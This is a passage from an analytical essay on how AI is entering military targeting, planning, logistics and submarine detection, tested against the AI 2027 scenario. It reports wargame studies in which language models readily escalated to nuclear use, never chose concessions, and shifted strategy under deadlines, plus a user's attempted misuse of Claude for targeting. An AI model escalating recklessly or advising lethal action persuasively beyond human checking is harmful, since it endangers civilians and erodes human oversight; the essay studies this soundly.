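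The bad information was about ten years old, so a language model did not invent it. Such military errors also predate AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

Defense One goes further and blames the pace, inferring from the outcome that Central Command chose targets faster than it could check the agency's entries against recent satellite imagery. The inference is plausible, but nobody has published a record of how long anyone spent on this target.

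Two claims about Maven show how faster targeting could leave less time for checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, says that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If gathering became instant and analysis took as long as before, the whole job would be about 33 times faster. An anonymous official cited by CSIS credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. If those gains multiply, the job is 50 times faster and takes 2 per cent of its former time, which is less than the 3 per cent people used to spend on analysis alone.

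Both men were giving rough figures, so the gap between 3 per cent and 2 per cent proves nothing about Central Command. It does show that very large speed-ups require cutting the time people spend thinking, because that is all that remains once the software has removed the delay in gathering data.

Better use of AI might have saved the school. The imagery needed to correct the old entry apparently existed, and a program could compare every proposed target with the latest imagery and flag any whose use seems to have changed. Lewis says militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

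### What the war achieved

The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies war, told Fortune (2026) that doing it that way would have been impossible, or almost impossible, without AI. By the end of March, Central Command reported more than 150 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed. A faster start may have made it possible to hit people and equipment that would otherwise have scattered.

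But Iran's government survived, and Khamenei's son took over. In June the United States and Iran announced a preliminary agreement to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but left Iran's nuclear programme to later talks (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, 2026). By August, two diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting without a lasting agreement (Al-Monitor, *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff*, 2026). The peace deal expired that month, according to *The Iran peace deal expires* (MacCammon, 2026). In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the strait.

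O'Connor also repeats an Axios report that Cooper told officials in July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Yet Iran could still keep the strait effectively closed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

The public evidence shows that AI sped up the campaign, especially on the first day, but not that it changed the outcome. AI may still have been useful, since nobody knows how the war would have gone without it. In a slower campaign, more Americans might have died or Iran might have kept more missiles. The war's aims may also have been out of reach for any bombing campaign, however good its intelligence. Still, the case is discouraging for the AGI scenarios because the United States had a large lead in AI, control of the air and a much weaker opponent without nuclear weapons.

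### Recognition and judgement

In November 2026 Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, said that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place in our ecosystem", but that "automated analysis on the intel community side, that doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). He thinks AI can help with research and searching data but cannot replace the human part of analysis, which he considers an art as well as a science.

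The first half of his statement fits the war. All American combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations, use Maven, and Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Without it, they would have to go back to moving information between systems by hand. The commands have therefore absorbed AI for recognising objects and combining sources. AI use is less consistent in the rest of the Pentagon. Fewer than half of the Pentagon's staff were using AI in June, and nobody had shown that the work was good, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026).

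The second half could describe either what AI can do or what the Army has put into service. Forecasting contests are some of the best public evidence on what AI can do, because intelligence analysts also make forecasts, such as whether a government will accept a ceasefire by the end of the month.

AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. A separate comparison in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

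So AI now forecasts about as well as the best people, and Damchik's statement describes the Army more convincingly than it describes the technology. The results also weaken one reason for expecting analysis to trail far behind cyber operations, namely that analysts wait too long to find out whether they were right. A contest can score hundreds of short-range questions within a few months, giving developers the feedback they need.

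But an intelligence analyst's job involves more than answering the kind of question set in a forecasting contest. Contest organisers write a precise question, set a closing date and settle the answer in public. An analyst often has to work out what to ask, for instance after noticing that a foreign army has quietly cancelled its soldiers' leave. Many of the relevant files are secret. The people the analyst studies may also be trying to mislead him, while few governments try to deceive a forecasting website.

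An intelligence agency could measure the difference by giving a model only the files from closed cases that were available before each event, then comparing its forecasts with those the agency's analysts made at the time. The model's training would have to end before the events, because otherwise its training data might include the outcomes. If a model beat the analysts across several hundred such cases, Damchik's objection would seem to rest on habit.

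### What better reasoning can find

*AI 2027* makes a claim too large for any contest to test. In its 2028 entry, superhuman AI draws better conclusions from data the United States already collects, and Agent-5 gives extremely compelling advice based on very little information.

The claim about existing data is sound, because people never look at most of it. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's satellites alone would take about 31,000 analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, nobody watched some of the drone footage. An AI no smarter than an average analyst could find a great deal in such data just by looking at all of it.

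It could also add up clues that are too weak for a busy person to bother with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much this can matter:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the odds that a warehouse holds missiles are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent, and that a new guard is 1.5 times as likely to appear if it does than if it does not. Seeing a new guard raises the probability to only 13 per cent. Ten independent clues of the same strength multiply the odds by about 58 (1.5 to the power of 10) and raise the probability to 85 per cent. An analyst watching hundreds of warehouses will not gather ten such clues about each one, but software could.

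The same formula shows when reasoning stops helping. If all ten reports repeat one old database entry, they count as a single clue, and the probability stays at 13 per cent. Minab was this type of mistake, because more reports based on the outdated entry would have raised confidence without adding information. A careful AI might detect that its sources share an origin, but only if the files record where each source came from.

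If a wooden decoy looks exactly like a real launcher in every available image, the images don't change the odds that it is real. Even a million copies of the best model couldn't tell the difference without new evidence, such as a heat reading or a report from an agent on the ground. An enemy who knows which clues the software looks for can also plant them. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that military AI, unlike consumer products, has to cope with incomplete data, deception and deliberate manipulation.

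Some secrets are not recorded in any file. A leader may discuss an attack only in person with two advisers, or may not yet have decided. AI could still estimate the chance of an attack, as the forecasting bots do. But even if its estimates are perfectly calibrated, no attack will come in four out of ten cases where it puts the chance at 60 per cent. A general deciding whether to strike first would want to know whether this was one of those cases, and the estimate cannot settle that.

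AI can reduce these limits by improving collection. It can suggest which warehouse the next satellite should photograph, and it could hack into new sources. But sensors still have to exist and be in range, which matters most in the search for hidden nuclear forces. AI can also lack access to data the military has already collected. CSET studied two other military processes and found that the main obstacle to AI was access to data, much of which sat in slides and spreadsheets at individual units. A more intelligent model would not remove this bureaucratic obstacle.

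The claim about compelling advice is more worrying than encouraging, because advice can be compelling and wrong. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) warns that operators who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets may become too willing to accept them. This problem could get worse if the model were more persuasive than its users, especially when they had little evidence to check its advice against.

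### Losing access to a model

US Central Command was using Claude in the war while the US government was trying to get rid of it. Anthropic had been the first company to put a frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, under terms that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When they renegotiated the contract in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

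The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Cipher Brief says the government had never before applied the designation to an American company. According to CSIS, the designation requires every Pentagon supplier to remove Claude from the products it uses in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the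 full court to rehear the case in October, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The first effect on adoption was that the Pentagon rushed to find other suppliers. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily start using other models, because connecting each one to classified systems takes a lot of work. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. This made it less vulnerable to a dispute with any one company but gave it more models to test, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not expand its testing staff, facilities or legal capacity to match.

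Replacing Claude over the dispute could also have shown how much targeting depended on that model. If Maven ran just as well with another language model, the military had absorbed language models in general but did not need Claude. If it ran just as well without any, language models had mattered much less than image recognition. The Pentagon has published neither comparison.

*AI 2027* does not include a break of this kind. Its White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, drops the idea after employees protest, and tightens its control over the company while continuing to use the model. A real government was willing to give up a model in the middle of a war, perhaps because rival companies offered others nearly as good. It would lose far more by cutting off a company with a long lead, as OpenBrain has in the scenario.

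Opponents that use American models can also lose access to them, as the Chinese hacking group did in 2025. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that an Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. Anthropic disclosed the attempt.

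## Planning and command: wargames, staff tools and logistics

*AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as by far the best strategist the United States has in mid-2028. The only evidence it gives is Agent-5's record in wargames and simulations. By then, officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations.

Strategy combines several jobs, and AI could be excellent at one and poor at another. Suppose an admiral has to keep an island garrison supplied while enemy submarines patrol the approaches. The admiral and staff have to:

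- draft options, such as one large convoy, several small ones or an airlift;
- check that each option is feasible, so that the ships have enough fuel, the port has working cranes and the escorts can arrive in time;
- choose an option, weighing the garrison's hunger against the risk to the ships;
- adjust the plan during the fight, when a storm closes the port or a submarine sinks the lead ship.

Drafting is easy to score for speed and quantity. Most feasibility checks can be scored too, because whether a ship has enough fuel is a matter of fact, and experienced officers can grade the rest. Choosing between options has no agreed score, because even after the battle nobody knows how the rejected option would have turned out. A simulation can score adjustments by their results, but the score means little if the simulated submarines behave differently from real ones. AI improves fastest where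 a machine can measure success, so it should become superhuman at drafting and checking feasibility first.

### The US Air Force's planning trials

The best public measurements come from the US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Teams of programmers spend about two weeks building tools for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Military crews then solve problems with and without the tools. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial, MASH, which combined three parts of battle management.

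The table's DASH 1 and DASH 2 figures come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The DASH 3 figures come from Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and the MASH figures come from Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

| Trial | Task | People alone | With AI | Quality of the AI's options |
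|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | Listing possible actions against a target | – | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in 8 seconds | Some not viable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Full courses of action | 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool |
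| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks | One tasking in 50–60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | No figure |

In DASH 2 the software drafted options 400 times as fast as people did. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said the software's errors were subtle, such as ignoring which sensor works in which weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was as accurate as people. It adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

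At this speed, checking becomes the bottleneck. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 6,000 would need 100 hours and, if 70 per cent were valid, would find 1,800 bad ones. In practice, the software would have to rank the options. If it showed an officer only the top five for each problem, it would already have rejected the other 295, and so made part of the choice before anyone decided that it should.

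DASH 3 produced the most striking comparison, 97 per cent against 48. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting navy ship, and an hour to solve them. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which the crews, unlike the best software, often misremembered under pressure. The company with the winning tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could process them.

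The comparison is also between the best AI tool and typical human performance. The best human crew may have done much better than 48 per cent, and the other tools may have done worse than 97 per cent. Weather caused some errors in DASH 2, but it entered the DASH 3 scenario only when organisers announced that an airfield had closed or a flight was late.

Some of these conditions made the test harder for the software than real use would be. The developers had only two weeks, and the AI models of September 2025 were much weaker than today's. Officers in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems, too many documents and too little time. DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that AI can already draft and check some plans better than an overloaded crew, but much weaker evidence that it can do so better than a rested and experienced staff.

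The 2026 trials have produced fewer figures. In MASH, an Air Force captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. Some of the gain may have come from a week of practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), though Ohlund saw the same acceleration as before.

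A later DASH trial moved towards choosing between plans. Its scenarios included mid-fight changes to the rules of engagement, and Ohlund described a shift to game theory and to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports no rate of viable plans. Such a rate would be harder to interpret anyway, because one viable plan can be much wiser than another.

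None of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. If the steps took equal time, fully automating the three steps covered by MASH would save at most 23 per cent of the total time. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents. The Air Force has run impressive trials of AI for combat planning, but it has not adopted the tools.

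### What winning a wargame shows

AI programs have already reached superhuman play in a version of the strategy game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to one another. *AI 2027* says that by 2028 AI will win every wargame the Pentagon can devise, and this may well happen. It is harder to say how much a commander could conclude from those wins.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three language models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. A rule simulating accidents occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more violent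 one.

Nine games had no deadline in the story and twelve did. The difference reversed the ranking:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 played differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it was restrained and its opponents learned to discount its threats, so it looked like the worst strategist and Claude looked like the best. As a deadline approached, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and read GPT-5.2's restraint as failing resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright.

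The sample is small, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the reversal. The reversal is still a reason for caution about calling a model the "best strategist". Claude's forecasts of its opponent were accurate until the opponent's situation changed. An army preparing for its first war in decades has the same problem, because war would change its enemy's situation too.

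The models also escalated readily. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. They could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when losing. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the accident rule made its chosen action more severe. No humans had played the same games, but Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

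A second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of games. It included 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The study varied the country being advised and the wording, and asked eight models every version five times, with the answers in random order, producing about 380,000 responses.

A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended a nuclear strike most often. The country being advised affected the answers more than the wording did, with models choosing a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible,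 because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

Jensen and colleagues could not grade any of these answers. Their scenarios have no correct solution, they collected no human answers for comparison, and they point out that experts disagree too. A human staff asked the same question on five different days might also give different answers.

The two studies got very different results from the same model. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. At 2 per cent a turn, about 20 per cent of 11-turn games would include a nuclear strike, and 11 turns was about the average length of games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 launched one in every deadline game it played. The difference is probably due to the design of the exercise, since Payne's games set a rival against the model, kept score and let a well-timed nuclear threat win. Newer models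 may behave differently from those tested, but their wargame results will still depend on the rules as well as the model.

The most important rules are those that govern the enemy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner can choose between a landing and a blockade. The landing has a 90 per cent chance of success if the enemy's reserves are far away and 20 per cent if they are near. The blockade has a 60 per cent chance either way. If q is the probability that the reserves are far away:

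landing's chance of success = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

In a simulation that sets q at 95 per cent, the landing has an 86.5 per cent chance of success, and an AI that picks it beats a cautious officer who picks the blockade. If the true value of q is 40 per cent, the landing has only a 48 per cent chance and the officer was right. The two plans are equally good when q is about 57 per cent, and an AI cannot learn from the simulation, however skilled it becomes there, whether the true value is above or below that.

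A stronger planner can make this worse. It searches more plans, so it is more likely to find one that works only because of an error in the simulation, just as a skilled player might find a wall in a computer game that soldiers can shoot through.

People have found such gaps before. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, then sank 16 American ships in a simulated attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. A planner that won every later round would have shown only that it could beat an enemy who followed the organisers' script. To learn more about Agent-5, the Pentagon would need opponents like Van Riper, with their own AI and permission to depart from the script.

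### Transportation Command in the Iran war

Military logistics already uses AI outside trials. US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo worldwide for the rest of the American military. When the Iran war began, the command's leaders moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building into the operations centre to sit beside the officers. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that they built roughly 33 applications in the first two weeks.

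Officers brought problems to the specialists, who had 24 hours to deliver a basic working tool and then improved it as people used it. The command's political adviser, for instance, faced hundreds of pages of State Department cables, so the specialists built a tool that picked out the ones likely to affect the command's work, such as those about access to bases or permission to fly over a country.

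Another tool tracked aircraft and cargo for 24 hours at a time. Each morning the commander could ask what had happened and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said this had previously taken a team of four or five people hours.

AI was only partly responsible for the pace. Moving the specialists into the room removed the delay of emailing requests to another building. The command had also been an early user of the Maven Smart System, so much of its data was already connected when the war started. A military without that preparation could buy the same language models and still take months to build its first useful tool.

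Some of the prototypes were still in use in November, so the command seems to have absorbed AI into its daily reporting, which gives officers the kind of information they need to adjust a plan. Other headquarters are moving the same way. In *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. The Air Force's deputy chief information officer told Mitchell that AI was a critical help in managing logistics, though as an aid to people rather than a replacement.

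A faster report speeds up cargo only if someone acts on it, and only as far as the available transport allows. A C-17 can carry one Abrams tank, so flying the 87 tanks of an armoured brigade to the Gulf takes 87 flights, however good the schedule. Each flight has to refuel at an airfield on the way or from a tanker in the air. The cable tool could warn that a government had closed its airspace, but the aircraft still had to fly the longer route. Ships can carry far more, but those bound for Kuwait or Bahrain have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran kept effectively closed.

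New transport also takes longer to arrive than new software. In July 2026, when some of the wartime applications were already months old, the command was still looking for partners to study autonomous cargo ships (Host, 2026, *TRANSCOM Seeks Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship Studies*). *AI 2027* includes a similar limit in its slowdown ending. In February 2028, AI designs robots at superhuman speed, but people and machines still have to buy, assemble and transport the equipment.

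Suppose moving a force overseas takes 480 hours, including 48 hours of planning. The other 432 hours are about how long a ship travelling at 20 knots takes to get from the American east coast to the Persian Gulf through the Suez Canal. The table shows how much time AI could save.

| Change | Planning | Movement | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 hours | 432 hours | 480 hours | – |
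| AI plans in one hour | 1 hour | 432 hours | 433 hours | 10% |
| A better plan makes the movement 10% faster | 48 hours | 389 hours | 437 hours | 9% |
| Both | 1 hour | 389 hours | 390 hours | 19% |

Nearly eliminating the planning time saves about 10 per cent, in line with the delay formula, or less if the first ships are already loading while the staff are still planning. A modestly better plan, with fewer half-empty ships or less queuing at the port, saves almost as much as planning instantly.

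Faster planning saves a much larger share of the total time when forces can reach their target quickly. If a crew takes 19 minutes to redirect aircraft that are 20 minutes from their target, cutting the planning to one minute reduces the total from 39 minutes to 21, or by 46 per cent. Faster AI planning should therefore affect air battles sooner than it shortens the time needed to send an army across an ocean.

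### A better plan with the same forces

The arithmetic so far includes only the time a plan saves, but a brilliant plan can also decide a war without new weapons. If AI could reliably produce such plans, software alone could have the strategic effects that the scenarios describe, and the slow work of building drones and missiles would matter less.

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is the best historical case for this view. The Allies had more tanks and artillery, but Germany was stronger in the air. The first German plan, from October 1939, sent the main attack through central Belgium, where the Allies expected it. General Erich von Manstein argued for sending the main force through the Ardennes, a hilly forest further south that the French defended thinly. Under the final plan, seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions took that route.

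The attack began on 10 May. The best Allied troops advanced into Belgium to meet it, as the Germans had hoped, while German armoured divisions crossed the River Meuse behind them on 13 May. A week later German tanks reached the Channel coast and cut off the Allied armies in the north. France signed an armistice on 22 June. If Germany had kept its first plan, its main force would probably have met those armies head-on in Belgium, and many historians think the campaign would have stalled.

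Wargames helped Germany plan its 1940 invasion of France. In *Strange Victory* (2000), the historian Ernest May describes how Ulrich Liss, a German intelligence officer, played the Allied commander in staff exercises and moved his reserves slowly, as he expected the French to. The exercises were useful because Liss had correctly judged how slow the French command would be, and computing power improves that kind of judgment less than any other part of a simulation.

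Manstein's plan avoided most of the prepared defence, which also answers Perry World House's objection that even the best route through such a defence would bring heavy losses. An AI that examined every road, bridge and enemy habit might find such openings more often than people do, and a country could exploit them with the forces it already has. That makes planning a more plausible source of sudden military advantage than the small savings in the table suggest.

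But the plan needed an army that could carry it out, and a slower one might have got stuck in a traffic jam in the forest. Germany had trained armoured divisions with radios in their tanks, and aircraft that bombed the French positions on the Meuse for hours. The army had also had seven more months to train and grow over the winter between the two plans. Its commanders adjusted well too. Heinz Guderian, whose tanks crossed the Meuse at Sedan, kept pushing west when his superiors wanted him to stop.

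Choosing the plan was difficult too. The army's leadership resisted Manstein's idea at first, moved him to another post, and adopted the plan only after Hitler backed it. The plan was a gamble because Allied aircraft could have caught the columns on the narrow roads. A general who received such a plan from an AI would have to decide whether it was brilliant or the product of a simulation error, which can be hard to tell in advance.

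A surprise of this kind also works only if the opponent fails to foresee it. In 1938 the French general André-Gaston Prételat ran an exercise in which German forces came through the Ardennes and reached the Meuse in 60 hours, close to the time the real attack later took. His superiors thought he was too pessimistic. A country whose AI was a few months behind its rival's might still have a model good enough to find the gap in its own line. If its generals believed the warning, it could then move its reserves without waiting for new equipment.

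## Finding submarines and mobile missiles: the sensors a first strike needs

The largest military effect in the AGI scenarios is the loss of a rival's second-strike force. This depends mostly on finding weapons that their owners work hard to hide, since even a brilliant plan cannot destroy a submarine that nobody has found. To neutralise the force, Aschenbrenner relies on better sensors, mouse-sized drones and missile defences, while *AI 2027* relies on perhaps a few thousand undersea drones.

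Countries hide their weapons in different ways. Britain keeps all of its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places. The United States has submarines, bombers and underground silos, but no missile trucks, because few Americans would accept them on their roads.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on whether AI will end mutual assured destruction. They told 80,000 Hours that a state could prevent a rival's second strike by destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cutting the networks that carry the order to fire, or building defences that stop the missiles. Most of the proposals in the AGI scenarios combine destroying the weapons with building missile defences, which takes five steps.

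| Step | What AI could improve with existing equipment | What would need new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Picking fainter sounds out of sonar recordings, searching more satellite images | More underwater microphones, drones and radar satellites |
| Identifying | Telling a submarine or launcher from a decoy | A second type of sensor close to the target |
| Tracking | Joining scattered sightings into a route | Drones that can keep up for weeks, hidden communications, more frequent satellite passes |
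| Striking all at once | Assigning weapons and timing the attack | Weapons within minutes of every target |
| Stopping what survives | Telling warheads from decoys in flight | Interceptors in large numbers |

### Searching ten million square kilometres

Navies have a standard formula for the chance of finding a moving submarine when they have no idea where it is:

P = 1 − exp(−N × w × v × t / A)

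N is the number of searchers, w is the width of the strip each one covers (twice the range of its sensor), v is the speed of each searcher, t is the search time and A is the search area. N × w × v × t is the total area the searchers sweep. Dividing it by A gives the average number of times a searcher would pass close enough to detect the submarine. The probability of detection never reaches 100 per cent, because the submarine may move into water that a searcher has already covered.

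Suppose a fleet of 3,000 drones, much cheaper than a navy, searches 10 million square kilometres at 10 km/h, with each drone covering a strip 2 km wide. The fleet would have a 13 per cent chance of finding a given submarine in a day and just over 63 per cent in a week.

More realistic values change the result a lot. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites a Chinese naval study of the range at which American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in a strait near Okinawa. A line of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km, so w would be 2 to 12 km. A drone's w would probably be near the bottom of that range, because a drone is too small to tow a long line and its machinery makes noise.

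Endurance also limits how many drones can search at once. Another Chinese study that Stefanick cites modelled a large American drone with an improved power source. It could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, which takes about 12 days, but only 560 km at 19 km/h. If the search area is 1,000 km from base, the round trip leaves 780 km for searching at the slower speed. At most 28 per cent of the fleet, or about 840 of the 3,000 drones, would then be searching at any time, even if recharging took no time.

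| Area searched by 840 drones at 9.3 km/h | Width covered | Chance in a day | Chance in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean, 10 million sq km | 2 km | 4% | 23% |
| Open ocean, 10 million sq km | 12 km | 20% | 79% |
| Coastal seas, 3 million sq km | 2 km | 12% | 58% |
| Coastal seas, 3 million sq km | 12 km | 53% | 99.5% |

Stefanick puts the waters where Chinese submarines patrol at roughly three million square kilometres, and he uses the same figure for Russian ones. The last row therefore supports *AI 2027*, since a few thousand drones with excellent sensors could probably find each Chinese missile submarine within a week. But that row gives every drone the best range of a ship's sonar, in deeper water than much of China's coastal seas, and assumes that China does nothing to counter the search. American submarines are quieter and patrol tens of millions of square kilometres, so even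 the first row overstates how easily drones could find them.

### Holding every submarine at once

Even an attacker that is likely to find any given submarine may be unlikely to find them all. If it has a 63 per cent chance of finding each of five submarines, and the searches are independent, it has about a 10 per cent chance of finding all five. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so retaliation from one missed submarine would leave the attacker with little it could call a victory.

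Stefanick works through a similar case with crewed vessels. Ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines, each in a known region of 600,000 square kilometres, and every hunter detects anything within 10 km. The hunters have about a 10 per cent chance of finding all five within 60 days and a 77 per cent chance within 180 days. The United States had only 50 attack submarines in 2022, and in a war it would need many of them elsewhere.

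These figures count a submarine as found if a searcher detects it at any point. A first strike needs to know where all five are at the same moment, so the attacker has to keep following the early finds while it looks for the rest. The share of time that it knows where a given submarine is comes to:

share tracked = average length of a trail ÷ (average length of a trail + average time to find the submarine)

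In the example with 3,000 drones searching, finding a submarine takes about seven days on average. If the drones then follow it for 30 days before losing it, the attacker knows its position 81 per cent of the time, and the positions of all five submarines 35 per cent of the time. For the attacker to know all five positions 99 per cent of the time, the drones would have to follow each submarine for more than nine years on average before losing it. The attacker would know roughly where to look for a submarine the drones had just lost, but even if they found it again within a day, they would still have to follow it for about 500 days on average to reach 99 per cent.

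No drone in these studies lasts nearly that long. A submarine could exhaust the modelled drone in little more than a day by speeding up to 19 km/h, though it would also make more noise. The drones would therefore have to work in relays. Stefanick argues that a replacement must always be within signalling distance, which he sets at a generous 10 km, because nobody knows where a trail will lead. He calculates that this would take about 100,000 drones across 10 million square kilometres. Spread evenly over the same area, 3,000 drones would be about 58 km apart.

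A superhuman planner might find a cheaper scheme. It could gather drones around each submarine after one drone detects it, but that drone would have to call the others across a long distance without the submarine hearing. It could also post drones outside enemy ports and follow each submarine as it leaves, which avoids the search. American attack submarines followed Soviet submarines this way in the Cold War, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

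The port scheme is the better of the two, but it concentrates the drones where the defender can most easily search. A submarine can also lead its followers past seabed microphones to expose them, which Cold War analysts called delousing. Large numbers make secrecy harder, as with AI hackers, because sooner or later one of 3,000 drones would end up in a fishing net or on a beach.

### What better analysis can add

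False alarms limit the steps that run on software. A more sensitive detection program picks up fainter submarines but also flags more background noise as submarines. A tracking program then joins some of these false contacts into convincing routes that no submarine took. According to Stefanick, once false alarms become dense enough, such programs can lose their targets even with unlimited computing power. A superhuman AI could raise that threshold by recognising noise better, but could not remove it.

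Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed the technologies most often expected to expose submarines. He found that only one, using AI to process passive sonar, can improve detection, and only incrementally. Passive sonar listens without making a sound, so it does not warn the target. In a talk on the study, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he argued that quantum sensors do not address the current technical limits, while satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible.

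An evolutionary improvement in detection can matter. If sound spreads evenly in all directions and AI learns to recognise signals a quarter as strong as before, the detection range doubles. In the original example, the chance of finding a submarine in a week rises from 63 to 87 per cent, and the chance of finding all five rises from 10 to 49 per cent. Navies could install such a program on the microphones they already have, and a rival might never learn of it. This is the clearest case of software-first adoption in undersea warfare, and the hardest for a rival to counter in time. The program would still cover only the waters near those microphones, and it would not help a drone keep up with its target.

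*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that in most of the areas it studied, ocean warming is also shortening the range at which sonar can detect submarines. Submarines are already so quiet that British and French missile submarines collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

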